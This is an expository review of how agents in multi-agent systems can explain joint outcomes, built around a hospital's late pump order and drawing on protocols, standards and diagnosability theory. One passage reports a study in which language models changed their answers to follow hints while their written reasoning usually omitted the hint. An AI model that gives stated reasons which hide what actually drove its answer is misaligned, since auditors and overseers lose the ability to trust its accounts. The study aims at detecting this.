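Asking one agent at a time is impractical when hundreds of agents contribute to a result. *A Decentralized Multilevel Agent Based Explainable Model for Fleet Management* (Tchappi, Mboula and colleagues, 2022) proposes combining explanations in stages for drone fleets. It uses a holonic system, in which each unit is made of smaller parts and is also part of something larger. A drone might belong to a group that covers one district, and the group to a fleet that covers a city. Explanations move up through the levels, and the user decides how much detail to receive. In a small test scenario, the method produced explanations at levels from the single drone upwards.

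Suppose 100 late drones belong to ten groups of ten. If each group summarises its own drones, the operator reads ten summaries instead of 100 explanations, and no unit has to process more than ten reports. The reduction grows with the size of the fleet.

The rule for summarising then determines which causes reach the operator. Suppose wind delayed seven drones in each of the ten groups, and the same map error delayed the other three. If each group reports only its most common reason, the operator receives ten reports of wind. The map error delayed 30 drones and is the only cause anyone could fix, but the first level of summaries omits it. If the groups instead reported how many drones each cause delayed, the summaries would include the map error. The groups could also list the affected drones, so that an investigator could go back down the hierarchy and check.

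The late pump fits this arrangement less well. The hospital could combine the accounts of its own two agents, but neither the supplier nor the carrier belongs to a larger unit that includes the hospital. Someone would have to create such a unit and decide who would run it.

### Comparing two accounts step by step

Two parties can also look for the cause by comparing their accounts directly. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a dialogue between parties who may disagree about the beliefs, plans and outside events that led a BDI agent to act. Each party has its own version of the sequence of these items, called a trace. They take turns revealing parts of their traces until they find where the traces differ or conclude that they agree.

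If the hospital manager questioned the planning agent this way, she might expect it to have believed there were no spare pumps and ordered at once. The agent would reveal that on 3 March it believed there were three. Their accounts would differ on that belief, so she would know what to investigate next. Neither side would have to disclose the rest of its trace, which could matter if the other side were a competitor.

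Dennis and Oren implemented the method and demonstrated it in a simple scenario. They expect one party to be a person and the other to be the agent whose behaviour needs explaining. Two agents could in principle use it on each other, but it would find only the points on which they disagree. The planning agent and the stock agent would agree that there were three spare pumps and find nothing wrong. The stock agent would disagree with the storeroom's system about 27 February, when the storeroom recorded three pumps leaving.

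Someone still has to decide which pairs of agents should compare accounts. Four agents form six possible pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. Agents would make far fewer comparisons if they checked only with those they had dealt with directly. In the pump case there would be three: the planning agent with the stock agent, the planning agent with the supplier's agent, and the supplier's agent with the carrier's agent. None of these includes the storeroom's system, which has the missing fact.

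### What still depends on one component

Dialogue between peers needs no central component, but Spotlight, Winikoff's interface and the top level of a drone hierarchy are each a single point of failure, because the user gets no combined answer while it is down. They store much less than a hub does, so their failure does less damage. If the hospital's coordinator breaks, the agents still have the records, and the hospital can start another coordinator once it has a list of the components and their responsibilities. An intruder who broke into the coordinator would find the questions and replies, but not every company's logs.

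A composer also handles fewer messages than a hub. The hub in the earlier example received about 173 million records a day, whether or not anyone asked a question. A coordinator that handled 100 enquiries a day, each as long as the pump enquiry, would send 800 questions and receive 800 replies.

The disadvantage is that an enquiry fails if any system on the path to the cause is unavailable. The eight steps for the pump involve five systems. If each is available 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five are available about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). Roughly one enquiry in 20 would fail at the first attempt, even with a perfect coordinator. The manager could try again the next day, as long as no company had deleted its records by then. A hub avoids this problem because it already has copies of the records.

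### Accounts that do not fit together

Agents that work together may each have a different picture of what the group is doing. Yan and colleagues expect the agents' explanations to be subjective and possibly inconsistent, since no agent has a complete picture to check against. Explanations also vary with an agent's position, since an agent that carries out tasks will tend to explain its own part of the work, while one that manages others can explain a result in terms of the organisation's goals.

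Houzé and colleagues' procedure can hide such disagreements because it sends each question to a single responsible component. In their example of a car crash, the driver first suggests that the car failed to stop. The manufacturer asks its software and engineering teams, both find no fault, and the coordinator drops that explanation. The driver then says the area was badly lit, so the question goes to the local authority. The manufacturer might have been right, but it had an interest in the answer and nobody else examined the car. Houzé and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet deal with deception or honest mistakes.

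A coordinator could ask both parties about each handoff between them. If the hospital's record of the order included a deadline and the supplier's did not, the coordinator could report the conflict instead of accepting the supplier's version. Settling conflicts by a vote would be risky, because the stock agent and the planning agent would outvote the storeroom even though their two counts are really the same count. A later section discusses the limits of what separate observers can work out from their combined accounts.

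### Results that nobody intended

Sometimes every local account is true and consistent with the others, but together they still do not explain the joint outcome. Yan and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose productivity falls. Some operators postponed a task and a manager followed a new procedure, each for a sensible local reason. None of them meant to lower productivity, so their intentions do not explain the fall.

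According to research that Yan and colleagues cite, people explain a group's behavior differently depending on how its members are connected. They attribute a department store full of unrelated shoppers to an outside circumstance, such as a sale, but explain friends shopping together by what the friends wanted to do. A composer that joins the agents' goals treats every group like the friends, so it will give a poor explanation when the result comes more from unconnected agents responding to the same circumstance.

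In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, four customer credits, each permitted, together broke the $40 limit. If an investigator circulated "the customer received too much" in a Spotlight-style system, the coordinator might find no component responsible for the total and so have no agent to ask, even though each agent could fully explain its own payment.

Only something that can observe all four payments can explain the total. Yan and colleagues suggest comparing the organisation's state with its specification, its explicit description of roles, plans and rules. Here the specification would contain the $40 limit, and the comparison would show that no agent had the job of enforcing it. A small component could keep the total and answer questions about it using only the customer, amount and date of each payment, so the designer does not need to collect every record. But the designer has to anticipate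 which totals will matter. If the organisation had not been set up to track credits for each customer, an investigator would have to go back to the agents' records.

### Whether an agent's stated reason is the real one

All these designs rely on local accounts, which may justify a decision without explaining it. Yan and colleagues distinguish the two. A justification gives reasons why a decision was good, which may differ from the process that produced it. The supplier's agent could truthfully say that standard shipping was cheaper, even if it had chosen that option only because it was first on the list.

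Language models make this a practical concern, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When they changed their answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed account is no more likely to be honest.

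Those models date from early 2025, and the percentages may differ for current ones. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. Written reasoning could therefore be a better guide to how a model planned a delivery route than to why it preferred one supplier. An auditor would be unwise to assume this without testing it, since an improper influence might matter in a choice between suppliers.

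The 2026 experiment by Love and colleagues gives less direct evidence, because its explainers were separate from the components they explained. It still shows that a local explainer can be wrong about its own component despite being close to the records. When all five explainers answered, the one for the planner often reported faults in plans that had none, and these false reports accounted for most of the errors in the merged answers.

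A hub that stores self-reports has the same problem. The stored text is good evidence of what the agent wrote and when, but the agent may have left out the real reason. Copying the report, protecting it from changes or giving it to a more capable explainer cannot restore that reason. But the hub also stores messages and actions, which an auditor can compare with the report. If the supplier's agent says it chose standard shipping because the order had no deadline, the auditor can at least check whether the order had one. In a distributed design, the auditor may receive only the agent's statement, unless the supplier also opens its black box.

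That comparison can show that a stated fact is false, but not whether a true one affected the decision. To test that, someone has to change the fact and see whether the decision changes, as Chen and colleagues did with the hints. The supplier could give its agent the same order several times with a deadline of 12 March and several times without one. If the agent chose standard shipping equally often in both cases, the missing deadline was not its reason. The supplier is best placed to run this test because it has the agent, but it also has the most to gain from the result, so an auditor would want to watch the test or repeat it.

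## What must agents share for their explanations to fit together?

The eight-question enquiry into the late pump succeeded because every component recognised the order, used words such as "late" and "spare" in the same way, and replied in a form that led to the next question. Agents from three organisations would not agree on these things by default. An explanation protocol has to establish that agreement in six layers, and the enquiry fails in a different way depending on which layer is missing.

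| Layer | What the agents share | What goes wrong with the late pump without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers | One way to refer to each order, agent and decision | The hospital asks about order 118, which the supplier has filed as 9042, and the supplier's component finds nothing. |
| Record format | The same fields, written the same way | The supplier writes 9 March as 3/9. The hospital reads it as 3 September, months after the delivery. |
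| Terms | The same meaning for each word | The carrier's "on schedule" means by the date it promised. The manager takes it to mean by the date the hospital needed the pump. |
| Links | Pointers from one agent's reason to another's action | The supplier's agent blames a missing deadline, but nothing connects this reason to the planning agent's decision about what to put in the order. |
| Message sequence | Which replies can follow which questions | The manager asks why nobody chose express shipping, and the supplier's agent treats the question as a new order. |
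| Access rules | Who may ask what | The supplier's agent cannot tell the hospital from a competitor, so it answers both or neither. |

Existing standards are strongest on identifiers and record formats. Work on shared terms and message sequences still consists mostly of prototypes and proposals.

### Identifiers and records

A trace ID connects the spans of one task, but an explanation often has to refer to a single decision within that task. Order 118 involved one decision about when to order, another about what to write in the order and another about shipping. A question about "order 118" could concern any of them, so each decision needs its own identifier.

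Repeated messages can also confuse an investigator. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In its current version, an agent that loses its connection while waiting for a reply has to resend the request with a new request ID (changelog, Model Context Protocol, 2026). If this happened to the pump order, the logs would contain two requests for one pump. If both requests had the same order number, the investigator could tell that the hospital meant to buy only one.

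The record format has to distinguish an empty field from one that nobody recorded. If the supplier's system leaves empty fields out of its records, an order without a deadline looks the same as an order whose deadline the system failed to save. The hospital would be at fault for not setting a deadline, but the supplier would be at fault for not saving it.

### Words that mean the same to both agents

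Agents can share terms through an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. Agents built in different ways need an ontology for their own inner workings as well as for things outside them, such as pumps and deliveries. For example, a planning agent with explicit beliefs and goals has nothing that obviously corresponds to a language model's weights.

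Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, reviewed research on explanation in belief-desire-intention agents and found that most of it was meant for human readers. They propose five mechanisms that would let such agents explain themselves to one another:

- a protocol for requesting explanations
- automatic and manual ways to collect explanatory material
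- identifiers for an agent's beliefs, plans and other internal items
- configurable methods for retrieving the material and building an explanation
- a uniform representation that other agents can process.

A simple prototype has the three mechanisms that a developer can build into a single agent. It lacks the two that different agents would have to agree on, the request protocol and the uniform representation.

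Later in 2025, Beaumont, Yan and Collier, in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, began to design the missing representation. They reuse the implementation, design and domain levels that Yan and colleagues defined for human readers, and have agents communicate at a level that both understand. Two agents written in the same programming language can exchange implementation details. Two BDI agents written in different languages can use the design level, with its beliefs and goals. A BDI agent and a language-model agent may have only the domain level in common, which has four kinds of item:

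| Domain level | What it covers in a BDI agent | The planning agent on 3 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What | Beliefs, events, actions and intentions | Three pumps are spare |
| Wish | Desires and goals | Provide a pump |
| How | Plans | Order later |
| Constraint | Rules | Do not order while a pump is spare |

In their worked example, the agents in two self-driving cars use different BDI languages. Car A brakes for a pedestrian whom Car B, behind it, has not detected. Car B sends a request that identifies its own design and programming language and asks about the action "brake". Car A finds the action in its store and traces it back through an intention and a goal to a belief that a pedestrian is at the crossing. Because both cars have BDI agents, Car A replies at the design level. Car B can then check whether it has a plan for that situation, and brake too.

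Beaumont and colleagues had not yet built a prototype of the ontology, so the example is untested. The cars would also need a second shared vocabulary, for driving, because Car B may recognise that "pedestrian at crosswalk" is a belief without being able to interpret the words. For the pump, the agents would need shared definitions of "spare", "deadline" and "delivered".

Beaumont and colleagues warn that information may get lost between levels. At the implementation level, their scheme distinguishes between beliefs an agent got from a source and beliefs it formed itself. At the design level both are beliefs, and at the domain level both are a "what". In the pump example, unless the ontology keeps the source as a separate property, the supplier's agent would receive "three pumps are spare" without any sign that the stock agent had reported it, and an investigator would not know whom to ask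 next.

Agents built on language models can avoid some of this work because they can read explanations in ordinary language. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) observes that such agents often already attach this kind of reasoning to their actions. But a fluent message can hide a disagreement about meaning. An agent that reads "the delivery is on schedule" will probably not ask whose schedule. If a formal vocabulary had separate terms for the promised date and the date of need, the sender would at least have to choose one.

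### Links from a reason to another agent's action

When the supplier's agent gives the missing deadline as its reason, an investigator next needs to ask whoever left the deadline out. In Houzé and colleagues' smart-home procedure, the coordinator looks up the responsible component in a list. With a link stored alongside the reason, the investigator could go straight to the planning agent's decision, even if nobody had put missing deadlines on that list.

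PROV, a W3C standard from 2013, provides a vocabulary for such links. It describes a history in terms of entities (such as a document or a count), activities that use or produce them, and agents responsible for the activities. Part of the pump's history would look like this:

```
Scheduling decision, 3 March    used             count of three pumps
Count of three pumps            generated by     stocktake, 24 February
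Stocktake, 24 February          associated with  stock agent
```

This connects the order date to the count, which the parent IDs in the hub's trace did not do. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents built on language models, recommends relations modelled on PROV for connecting the actions, tools and documents of several agents.

A PROV link records that the planning agent used the count, but not whether the count was a reason for its decision. An agent may use a hundred pieces of information and base its decision on one. PROV can record which plan an agent followed, but it has no standard relation for why the agent chose it. A designer would have to add one, and any reason the agent entered would be a self-report.

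### A sequence of questions and answers

Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations*, designed a message sequence for agents that make recommendations. It has two roles: the explainee asks, and the explainer recommends and explains. Their messages carry five types of data. *Q* is a query, *R* a recommendation, *E* an explanation, *F* a lasting feature of the user, such as being vegetarian, and *M* a motive for rejecting a recommendation. *R′* is an alternative recommendation that the explainee has in mind, and a question mark means that an item is optional. There are 13 messages:

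| Message | Sender | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query(*Q*) | Explainee | Request a recommendation |
| Recommendation(*Q*, *R*) | Explainer | Recommend *R* |
| Why(*Q*, *R*) | Explainee | Ask for the reason for *R* |
| Details(*Q*, *R*, *E*) | Explainer | Explain *R* |
| Unclear(*Q*, *R*, *E*) | Explainee | Ask for a better explanation |
| WhyNot(*Q*, *R*, *R′*) | Explainee | Ask why the explainer did not recommend *R′* |
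| Comparison(*Q*, *R*, *R′*, *E*) | Explainer | Accept that *R′* is possible and compare it with *R* |
| Invalid(*Q*, *R′*, *E*) | Explainer | Explain why *R′* is not acceptable |
| Accept(*Q*, *R*, *E*?) | Explainee | Accept *R* |
| Prefer(*Q*, *R*, *R′*) | Explainee | Choose *R′* after a comparison |
| Override(*Q*, *R*, *R′*) | Explainee | Insist on *R′* although the explainer called it invalid |
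| Collision(*Q*, *R*, *F*, *E*?) | Explainee | Reject *R* because it conflicts with a lasting feature |
| Disapprove(*Q*, *R*, *M*, *E*?) | Explainee | Reject *R* for another reason |

An explainee uses "Why" to request an ordinary explanation, which covers only the recommendation, and "WhyNot" to request a contrastive one, which compares the recommendation with something the explainee expected instead. In the paper's example, an agent recommends an Asian restaurant and the user asks why it did not recommend the local steakhouse. If the steakhouse is acceptable, the agent might reply that the Asian restaurant is closer. If steak conflicts with the user's diet, the agent says so, and the user can accept the original recommendation or override the agent.

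This sequence might have prevented the late pump. On 9 March, the supplier's agent could have recommended standard shipping before shipping the pump. If the planning agent had replied with Why, the supplier's agent could have answered that standard shipping was the cheapest option for an order with no deadline. The planning agent would then have learned that it had left out the deadline, in time to correct the order. But agents in this protocol explain themselves only on request. An earlier protocol for recommending meals attached an explanation to every suggestion, and Ciatto and colleagues dropped this because unrequested explanations can burden the reader. If the planning agent had seen nothing wrong, it would have sent Accept, and the pump would still have been late.

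Nearly every message repeats the original query and the recommendation it concerns. This makes the messages longer, but an auditor who has only the supplier's records can tell what each message was about.

The protocol works less well for explaining a joint outcome after the event. It has only two parties, and none of the explainer's four messages means "I do not know", "I am not allowed to tell you" or "ask the planning agent". An investigator would want a separate message for each of these, since a single "gives up" reply was already ambiguous in the pump enquiry. Override is also a problem for auditors, because it forces the explainer to update its knowledge and so would change the agent they are examining.

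Ciatto and colleagues also wrote PyXMas, an open-source Python library that implements the protocol. It provides one ready-made behaviour for the agent that starts the exchange and another for the agent that responds. Each behaviour is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them when a message arrives. For example, after sending Why, the first agent waits for Details. Developers add the parts specific to their agents, such as how to compute a recommendation, explain it and judge an explanation from someone else.

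PyXMas defines the order of messages but deliberately leaves the content of explanations to its users. It requires only that agents can convert its five data types to text and back. The hospital and the supplier could therefore both install PyXMas, exchange messages in the correct order and still misunderstand each other's explanations, because one wrote in formal logic and the other in English. Studies of how well the library works for people were left for future work.

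### Testing whether two agents agree

An agent that receives an explanation also needs a way to decide what to do with it. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, define what they call PEX agents, each of which has five functions:

- PREDICT returns a prediction *y* for a case *x*.
- EXPLAIN returns an explanation *e* for that prediction.
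- LEARN updates the agent's current hypothesis.
- MATCH(*y*, *y′*) is true if two predictions match.
- AGREE(*e*, *e′*) is true if two explanations agree.

When one agent sends a prediction with an explanation, the receiving agent checks whether each agrees with its own. It replies RATIFY if both agree, and REVISE if both agree only after it has updated its hypothesis. It replies REFUTE if it keeps its own view, for example when the predictions match but the explanations do not. It replies REJECT if the prediction and the explanation are both unacceptable.

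Suppose that on 9 March the planning agent predicts that the pump will arrive by 12 March, because that is the date in its task. The supplier's agent predicts 14 March, because standard shipping takes five days. The mismatch would be visible five days before the late delivery.

The tests only work if MATCH and AGREE return the same results for both agents, a condition Baskar and colleagues call compatibility. If the hospital treats dates within one day of each other as a match and the supplier allows three days, 12 and 14 March match for the supplier's agent but not for the planning agent. Baskar and colleagues suggest that agents could establish common ground in a preliminary exchange, but they do not specify one. AGREE is also hard to define for explanations in ordinary language, because deciding whether two reasons are the same may require a trained model.

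Baskar and colleagues use the replies to define when explanations are intelligible. A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both agents. REFUTE alone isn't enough, because an agent that sends it may have understood the explanation and disagreed, or may not have understood it.

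They applied the definition to an earlier study in which a radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays. They classified 17 of the radiologist's responses as RATIFY, 11 as REFUTE and 2 as REJECT, so only 17 sessions counted as intelligible for the radiologist. This is probably an undercount, because in one refuted case the radiologist pointed out that the explanation omitted a cloudy area in the upper right lung, which suggests that the radiologist had understood it. In four cases the radiologist thought the prediction was right but the explanation was incomplete or wrong, so testing only the predictions would have missed the problem.

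Explanations can also work in only one direction. In another study that Baskar and colleagues re-examine, researchers gave neural networks chemical knowledge in logical form. The knowledge improved predictions on 71 of 73 datasets for one kind of network and on 63 for another, but chemists could not understand the resulting models. Similarly, a supplier's agent might make good use of the hospital's reasons but give reasons the hospital could not use.

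Two agents can agree on something false, such as the three spare pumps, just as they can in the trace dialogue that Dennis and Oren propose. The PEX model handles this with an oracle, an agent whose predictions are always correct. In the pump example, the nearest equivalent is someone who goes to the storeroom and counts. Baskar and colleagues prove that if one of two compatible agents has the oracle's answer, and the two reach a consensus, both will match the oracle, so a single count could correct both agents.

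The proof requires MATCH to be transitive, meaning that if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*. A tolerance breaks this rule. With a tolerance of one day, 14 March matches 13 March and 13 March matches 12 March, but 14 March does not match 12 March. Companies that compare dates with a tolerance would lose the guarantee.

Two agents could keep refuting each other forever, so one version of the protocol limits how many times they may repeat a step. This ensures that the session ends, though the agents may still disagree. The model also assumes that messages always arrive and that each agent finishes one session before starting another. A supplier with thousands of customers would need a version that handles many sessions at once.

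### Who may ask

Answers to contrastive questions can reveal more than intended. A competitor posing as a customer could send the supplier's agent a series of orders, ask why it did not choose express shipping for each one, and gradually work out its pricing rules. Because each answer would reveal little on its own, an access rule may need to limit how many questions someone can ask, as well as which ones.

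The rule also has to specify how much each person receives. Raza and colleagues suggest producing several views of the same records, with a plain summary for users, a full trace for developers and signed evidence for auditors. For the late pump, the hospital manager might learn that standard shipping was cheaper, while an auditor could also see the prices. The companies would have to agree on these views in advance, since the supplier is unlikely to disclose its prices once there is a dispute.

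### What current standards carry

OpenTelemetry has added span conventions for generative AI and agents. They standardise the names of operations, such as calling a model, invoking an agent and running a tool, and of details such as which model ran. Operators can choose to record prompts and replies, which may contain an agent's stated reasons. OpenTelemetry was still developing these conventions in 2025, so operators should record which version each agent used.

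Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for delegating tasks between agents from different companies. Google released it in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation. The foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* presents it as already in production use. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026 and added signed cards. A signature would help the supplier's agent confirm who is contacting it, but someone must still decide what that company may ask.

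The hospital's planning agent could use A2A to find the supplier's agent and hand over the order. But the choice of shipping would remain hidden because, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, A2A does not describe what an agent calls inside its own process. The supplier's agent could mention its reason in a message, but only as text that the receiver would have to interpret.

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and the target date for the next is 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026). The July version standardizes the names used for W3C trace information in requests. Some tools already included this information, but with standard names one trace can follow a call from the agent through the tool's server to whatever that server calls next, according to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). MCP's own logging feature is also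 being phased out, with OpenTelemetry as a suggested replacement, so MCP increasingly relies on other standards for record-keeping.

Two other changes in the July version are relevant to the pump case. Results that list or read data must now include a freshness period, which tells the agent how long it may reuse them. This would not have exposed the old count, because the period applies to the age of the reply, not the stocktake. A reply sent on 3 March could count as fresh for an hour even though the stocktake was seven days old. The other change lets a server reply that it needs more information. If the supplier's ordering tool had requested a deadline this way, the planning agent would have had to supply one or decline, and either response would have left a record.

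| Standard | Version | What it carries | Where a reason could go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | In development in 2025 | Calls to models, agents and tools | Recorded messages or custom attributes |
| PROV | 2013 | Who did what, and what they used and produced | A named plan, or a custom relation |
| A2A | 1.0, March 2026 | Agents' abilities, tasks and results | Text in a message |
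| MCP | 28 July 2026 | Requests to tools, their results and trace information | Text in a result |

All four mainly carry events, and they allow agents to include reasons but don't define them. A company that adopted all four could follow the pump order from the hospital to the carrier and see which data each step used. It would still need to agree with the other companies on how to express why an agent chose one option over another.

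### Saying in advance what agents should do

An explanation often depends on what someone expected. The order's missing deadline counts as the planning agent's error only once someone establishes that the agent should have included one. *Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes writing such expectations down in an Agent Contract. The contract lists an agent's obligations, permissions and prohibitions, what counts as a violation, and who is accountable. If it required a date of need on every order, a program could detect the missing deadline as a breach on 9 March.

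*Let's Talk This Out* uses a different kind of contract, in which a component guarantees a result only under stated assumptions. The supplier's agent might guarantee on-time delivery on the assumption that every order includes a deadline. Many designers fix such contracts before a system runs, but in *Let's Talk This Out*, agents negotiate a new assumption while the system is running if the old one is violated. The two agents could agree that the supplier would use a default deadline of three days whenever an order lacked one.

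Checking each agent against its own contract can still miss a joint failure, such as the four credits that were each permitted but together exceeded the $40 limit, unless one contract makes a particular agent responsible for the total.

The ICML paper also proposes a Research Contract, which researchers would complete before developing an explanation method. It has six elements: what needs explaining, who needs the explanation, the unit an investigator can intervene on, the limits for evaluating the result, the adversarial context, and the auditing requirements. For the late pump, the unit might be a single field of the order, and the adversarial context would include a supplier that wants to avoid blame.

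The case for this contract is based on a review of 2,381 papers related to multi-agent systems, published at leading machine-learning venues between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 65 per cent did not specify who the explanation or system was for, 76 per cent gave no quantitative limits for evaluation, and 99 per cent did not address auditing requirements. Many papers on multi-agent systems are about training agents to cooperate, and their readers would not expect a section on audits. The 99 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that an auditor will find little help in this literature, but weaker evidence that researchers who work on explanation neglect auditors to the same degree. The paper's case studies cover warehouse robots, autonomous vehicles and language-model agents.

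### A packet for each decision

Raza and colleagues propose a standard record called the Minimal Explanation Packet, which an agent would produce for each outcome. A typical packet contains:

- a short summary of the plan, with the main decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected
- references to the evidence, with hashes of the sources
- the inputs, outputs and errors of each tool
- any safety rules the agent triggered and any signs of unfair treatment
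- signatures and timestamps
- estimates of energy use and computation.

In a multi-agent system, links based on PROV would connect the agents' packets. The rejected alternatives are especially useful for explaining the late pump. The supplier's packet could show whether its agent considered express shipping, and the planning agent's packet could show that it considered ordering on 3 March.

A program called a gate would check each packet before the agent's decision took effect. It would verify the signature, compare the hashes with the trace, test whether the agent's actions agreed closely enough with its plan, and compare outcomes across groups of people for signs of unfairness. If a check failed, the gate would flag the decision, notify a person and reverse the action. Like the citation check in *EAIR*, the gate would catch references that do not match the records.

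The pump order would probably have passed the gate, because the planning agent planned to order later and did so, its packet would have correctly cited the count it received, and no one had tampered with anything. The gate would have stopped the order only if it also checked for a missing deadline, and an Agent Contract would help with that check. Raza and colleagues present the packet in a survey, without testing it on a working system. "Minimal" packets with full tool inputs and outputs could also be nearly as large as the traces they come from.

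### What a common format costs

Without a common format, each pair of formats needs two translators, one in each direction, so ten formats need 90. With a common format, each of the ten needs one translator into it and one out of it, or 20 in all. For *n* formats the totals are *n*(*n* − 1) and 2*n*, which are equal when *n* is three. The four agents in the pump example would need 12 translators without a common format and 8 with one, a modest saving, but the saving grows quickly as formats are added. Adding an eleventh format to the first ten takes 20 new translators without a common format and only two with one.

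With a common format, every message between agents that use different formats passes through two translations instead of one, and the common format may have no place for something that only one agent can express. Suppose the stock agent records a 70 per cent chance that at least one pump is still spare, but the common format has only a field for the number of spare pumps. The planning agent receives "3", without the warning that there may be none. A direct translator between the two agents could have kept that warning. Designers can add fields, but a format with a field for everything is harder to implement, and many agents will leave the optional fields blank.

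Revising a protocol can also remove distinctions. Until July 2026, an MCP server that could not find the requested data returned a specific error code for that problem. It now returns the general code for invalid parameters, in line with an older standard. If the storeroom's records were missing and the log kept only the code, an auditor could no longer tell a missing record from a badly written request. MCP features now remain available for at least 12 months after they are marked as outdated, which is enough time for developers to update an agent. But an auditor who opens records after seven years would need to know which version of MCP produced them and have a copy of that version's rules.

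Agents can reduce the loss by keeping the original record and sending a pointer to it with the translated one. Agents that have more in common can also bypass the shared format, as when Beaumont and colleagues' two cars communicate at the design level. In either case, developers still have to connect each agent's internal terms to the shared ones and update the connection whenever either side changes.

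A central hub needs most of this agreement as well. It cannot match the hospital's order to the supplier's record without common identifiers, and storing both in one database does not reveal that "on schedule" meant different things to the two companies. Its explainer also needs links to find out what a decision relied on. The hub saves work mainly on the message sequence, because its explainer can read the records without querying each agent. It replaces rules between companies with rules about who may search the store, and it needs only ten translators for ten formats, since nothing has to be translated back. But a hub that stores only the translated records permanently loses whatever the translation left out. If the agents keep their own records, an investigator can still go back to the stock agent's and find the 70 per cent.

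## Can separate observers explain as much as one central observer?

Records can be consistent with each other and still contain too little information to identify a cause. Theory can sometimes show this in advance. Engineers who study fault diagnosis treat a machine or network as a discrete-event system, which moves between states through separate events such as "order placed". Observers can see some of these events but usually not the fault itself, so they have to infer it from the events they can see.

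### What an observer can know

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, defines this inference precisely. The definition starts from every run that the system could produce. An observer knows that a fault has happened if the fault occurs in every run that would have looked the same to that observer so far. A system is diagnosable if, whenever the fault happens, the observer eventually knows that it did. In symbols, this is

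G(*e* → F K<sub>a</sub> P *e*),

where *e* is the fault, G means "at all times", F means "eventually", K<sub>a</sub> means "observer *a* knows that", and P means "at some point so far".

Detecting a fault eventually may be too late for an audit. In one of Bollig's examples, the observer always detects the fault but can take any length of time, and by then the companies may have deleted the records that would explain it. A stricter definition therefore requires the observer to know of the fault within a fixed number of steps, *D*.

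Codiagnosability applies the same idea to several observers who each see only some of the events. Bollig traces it to work by Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis in 2000. A system is codiagnosable if, whenever the fault happens, at least one observer knows within *D* steps, using only its own observations:

G(*e* → X<sup>D</sup> (K<sub>1</sub> P *e* ∨ … ∨ K<sub>n</sub> P *e*)),

where X<sup>D</sup> means "*D* steps later" and ∨ means "or". The observers do not compare what they have seen, and any one of them can raise the alarm. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, which extends the definition to systems with probabilities, treats central diagnosis as the special case with a single observer.

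A central observer who sees everything the separate observers see, in the right order, does at least as well as they do, because an extra observation can only rule out possible runs. Every codiagnosable system is therefore diagnosable by that central observer. But a system with only two events can be diagnosable by the central observer without being codiagnosable.

### Two events seen separately

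Suppose the hospital's planning agent should wait for the stock agent's reply before placing an order. It does so in a normal run, but in the faulty run it orders before the reply arrives.

| Observer | Normal run | Faulty run | Can it identify the fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees both events in order | reply, order | order, reply | Yes |
| Sees only the reply | reply | reply | No |
| Sees only the order | order | order | No |

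The system is diagnosable but not codiagnosable. Combining the logs afterwards would not help, because one contains only "reply" and the other only "order", and together they do not show which event came first.

The result depends on what an observer records while other agents are acting. In *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (2020), an event that an observer cannot see adds nothing to its record, as in the table. Bollig's observers instead count every step, including those at which they see nothing. If the task always starts at step 1, the observer of replies sees the reply at step 1 in the normal run and at step 2 in the faulty one, so it can identify the fault alone. If the task can start at any step, neither observer can identify the fault alone, but together they can do so by comparing step numbers, so a shared clock can be as useful as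 a central observer.

### Confirming that nothing went wrong

An auditor often has to establish that a fault did not happen. Bollig reports that for one observer, detecting a fault and confirming its absence within a fixed delay are either both possible or both impossible in a given system. With separate observers, a system may allow either one without the other.

Suppose a faulty delivery always sets off an alarm one step later, sometimes at the hospital and sometimes at the supplier. Whichever one receives the alarm knows about the fault. Until it receives an alarm, neither can rule out a fault, because the other might already have received an alarm.

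Now suppose a correct order produces one receipt, which goes to either the hospital or the supplier, and a faulty order produces none. After a correct order, the company with the receipt knows nothing went wrong. After a faulty order, neither company has a receipt, but each can't rule out that the other has one. A single message from either company ("we have no receipt") would reveal the fault to the other.

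A designer can check for such gaps before a system runs. Bollig notes that diagnosability and codiagnosability can be decided in time polynomial in the size of the model. But the model has to include every possible run, because if it leaves one out, an observer may be certain of a fault that never happened. For BDI agents, a designer can start building such a model from their explicit plans. Nobody has a comparable list of plans for an agent built on a language model, so for those agents the theory is more useful for finding gaps in the records than for proving there are none.

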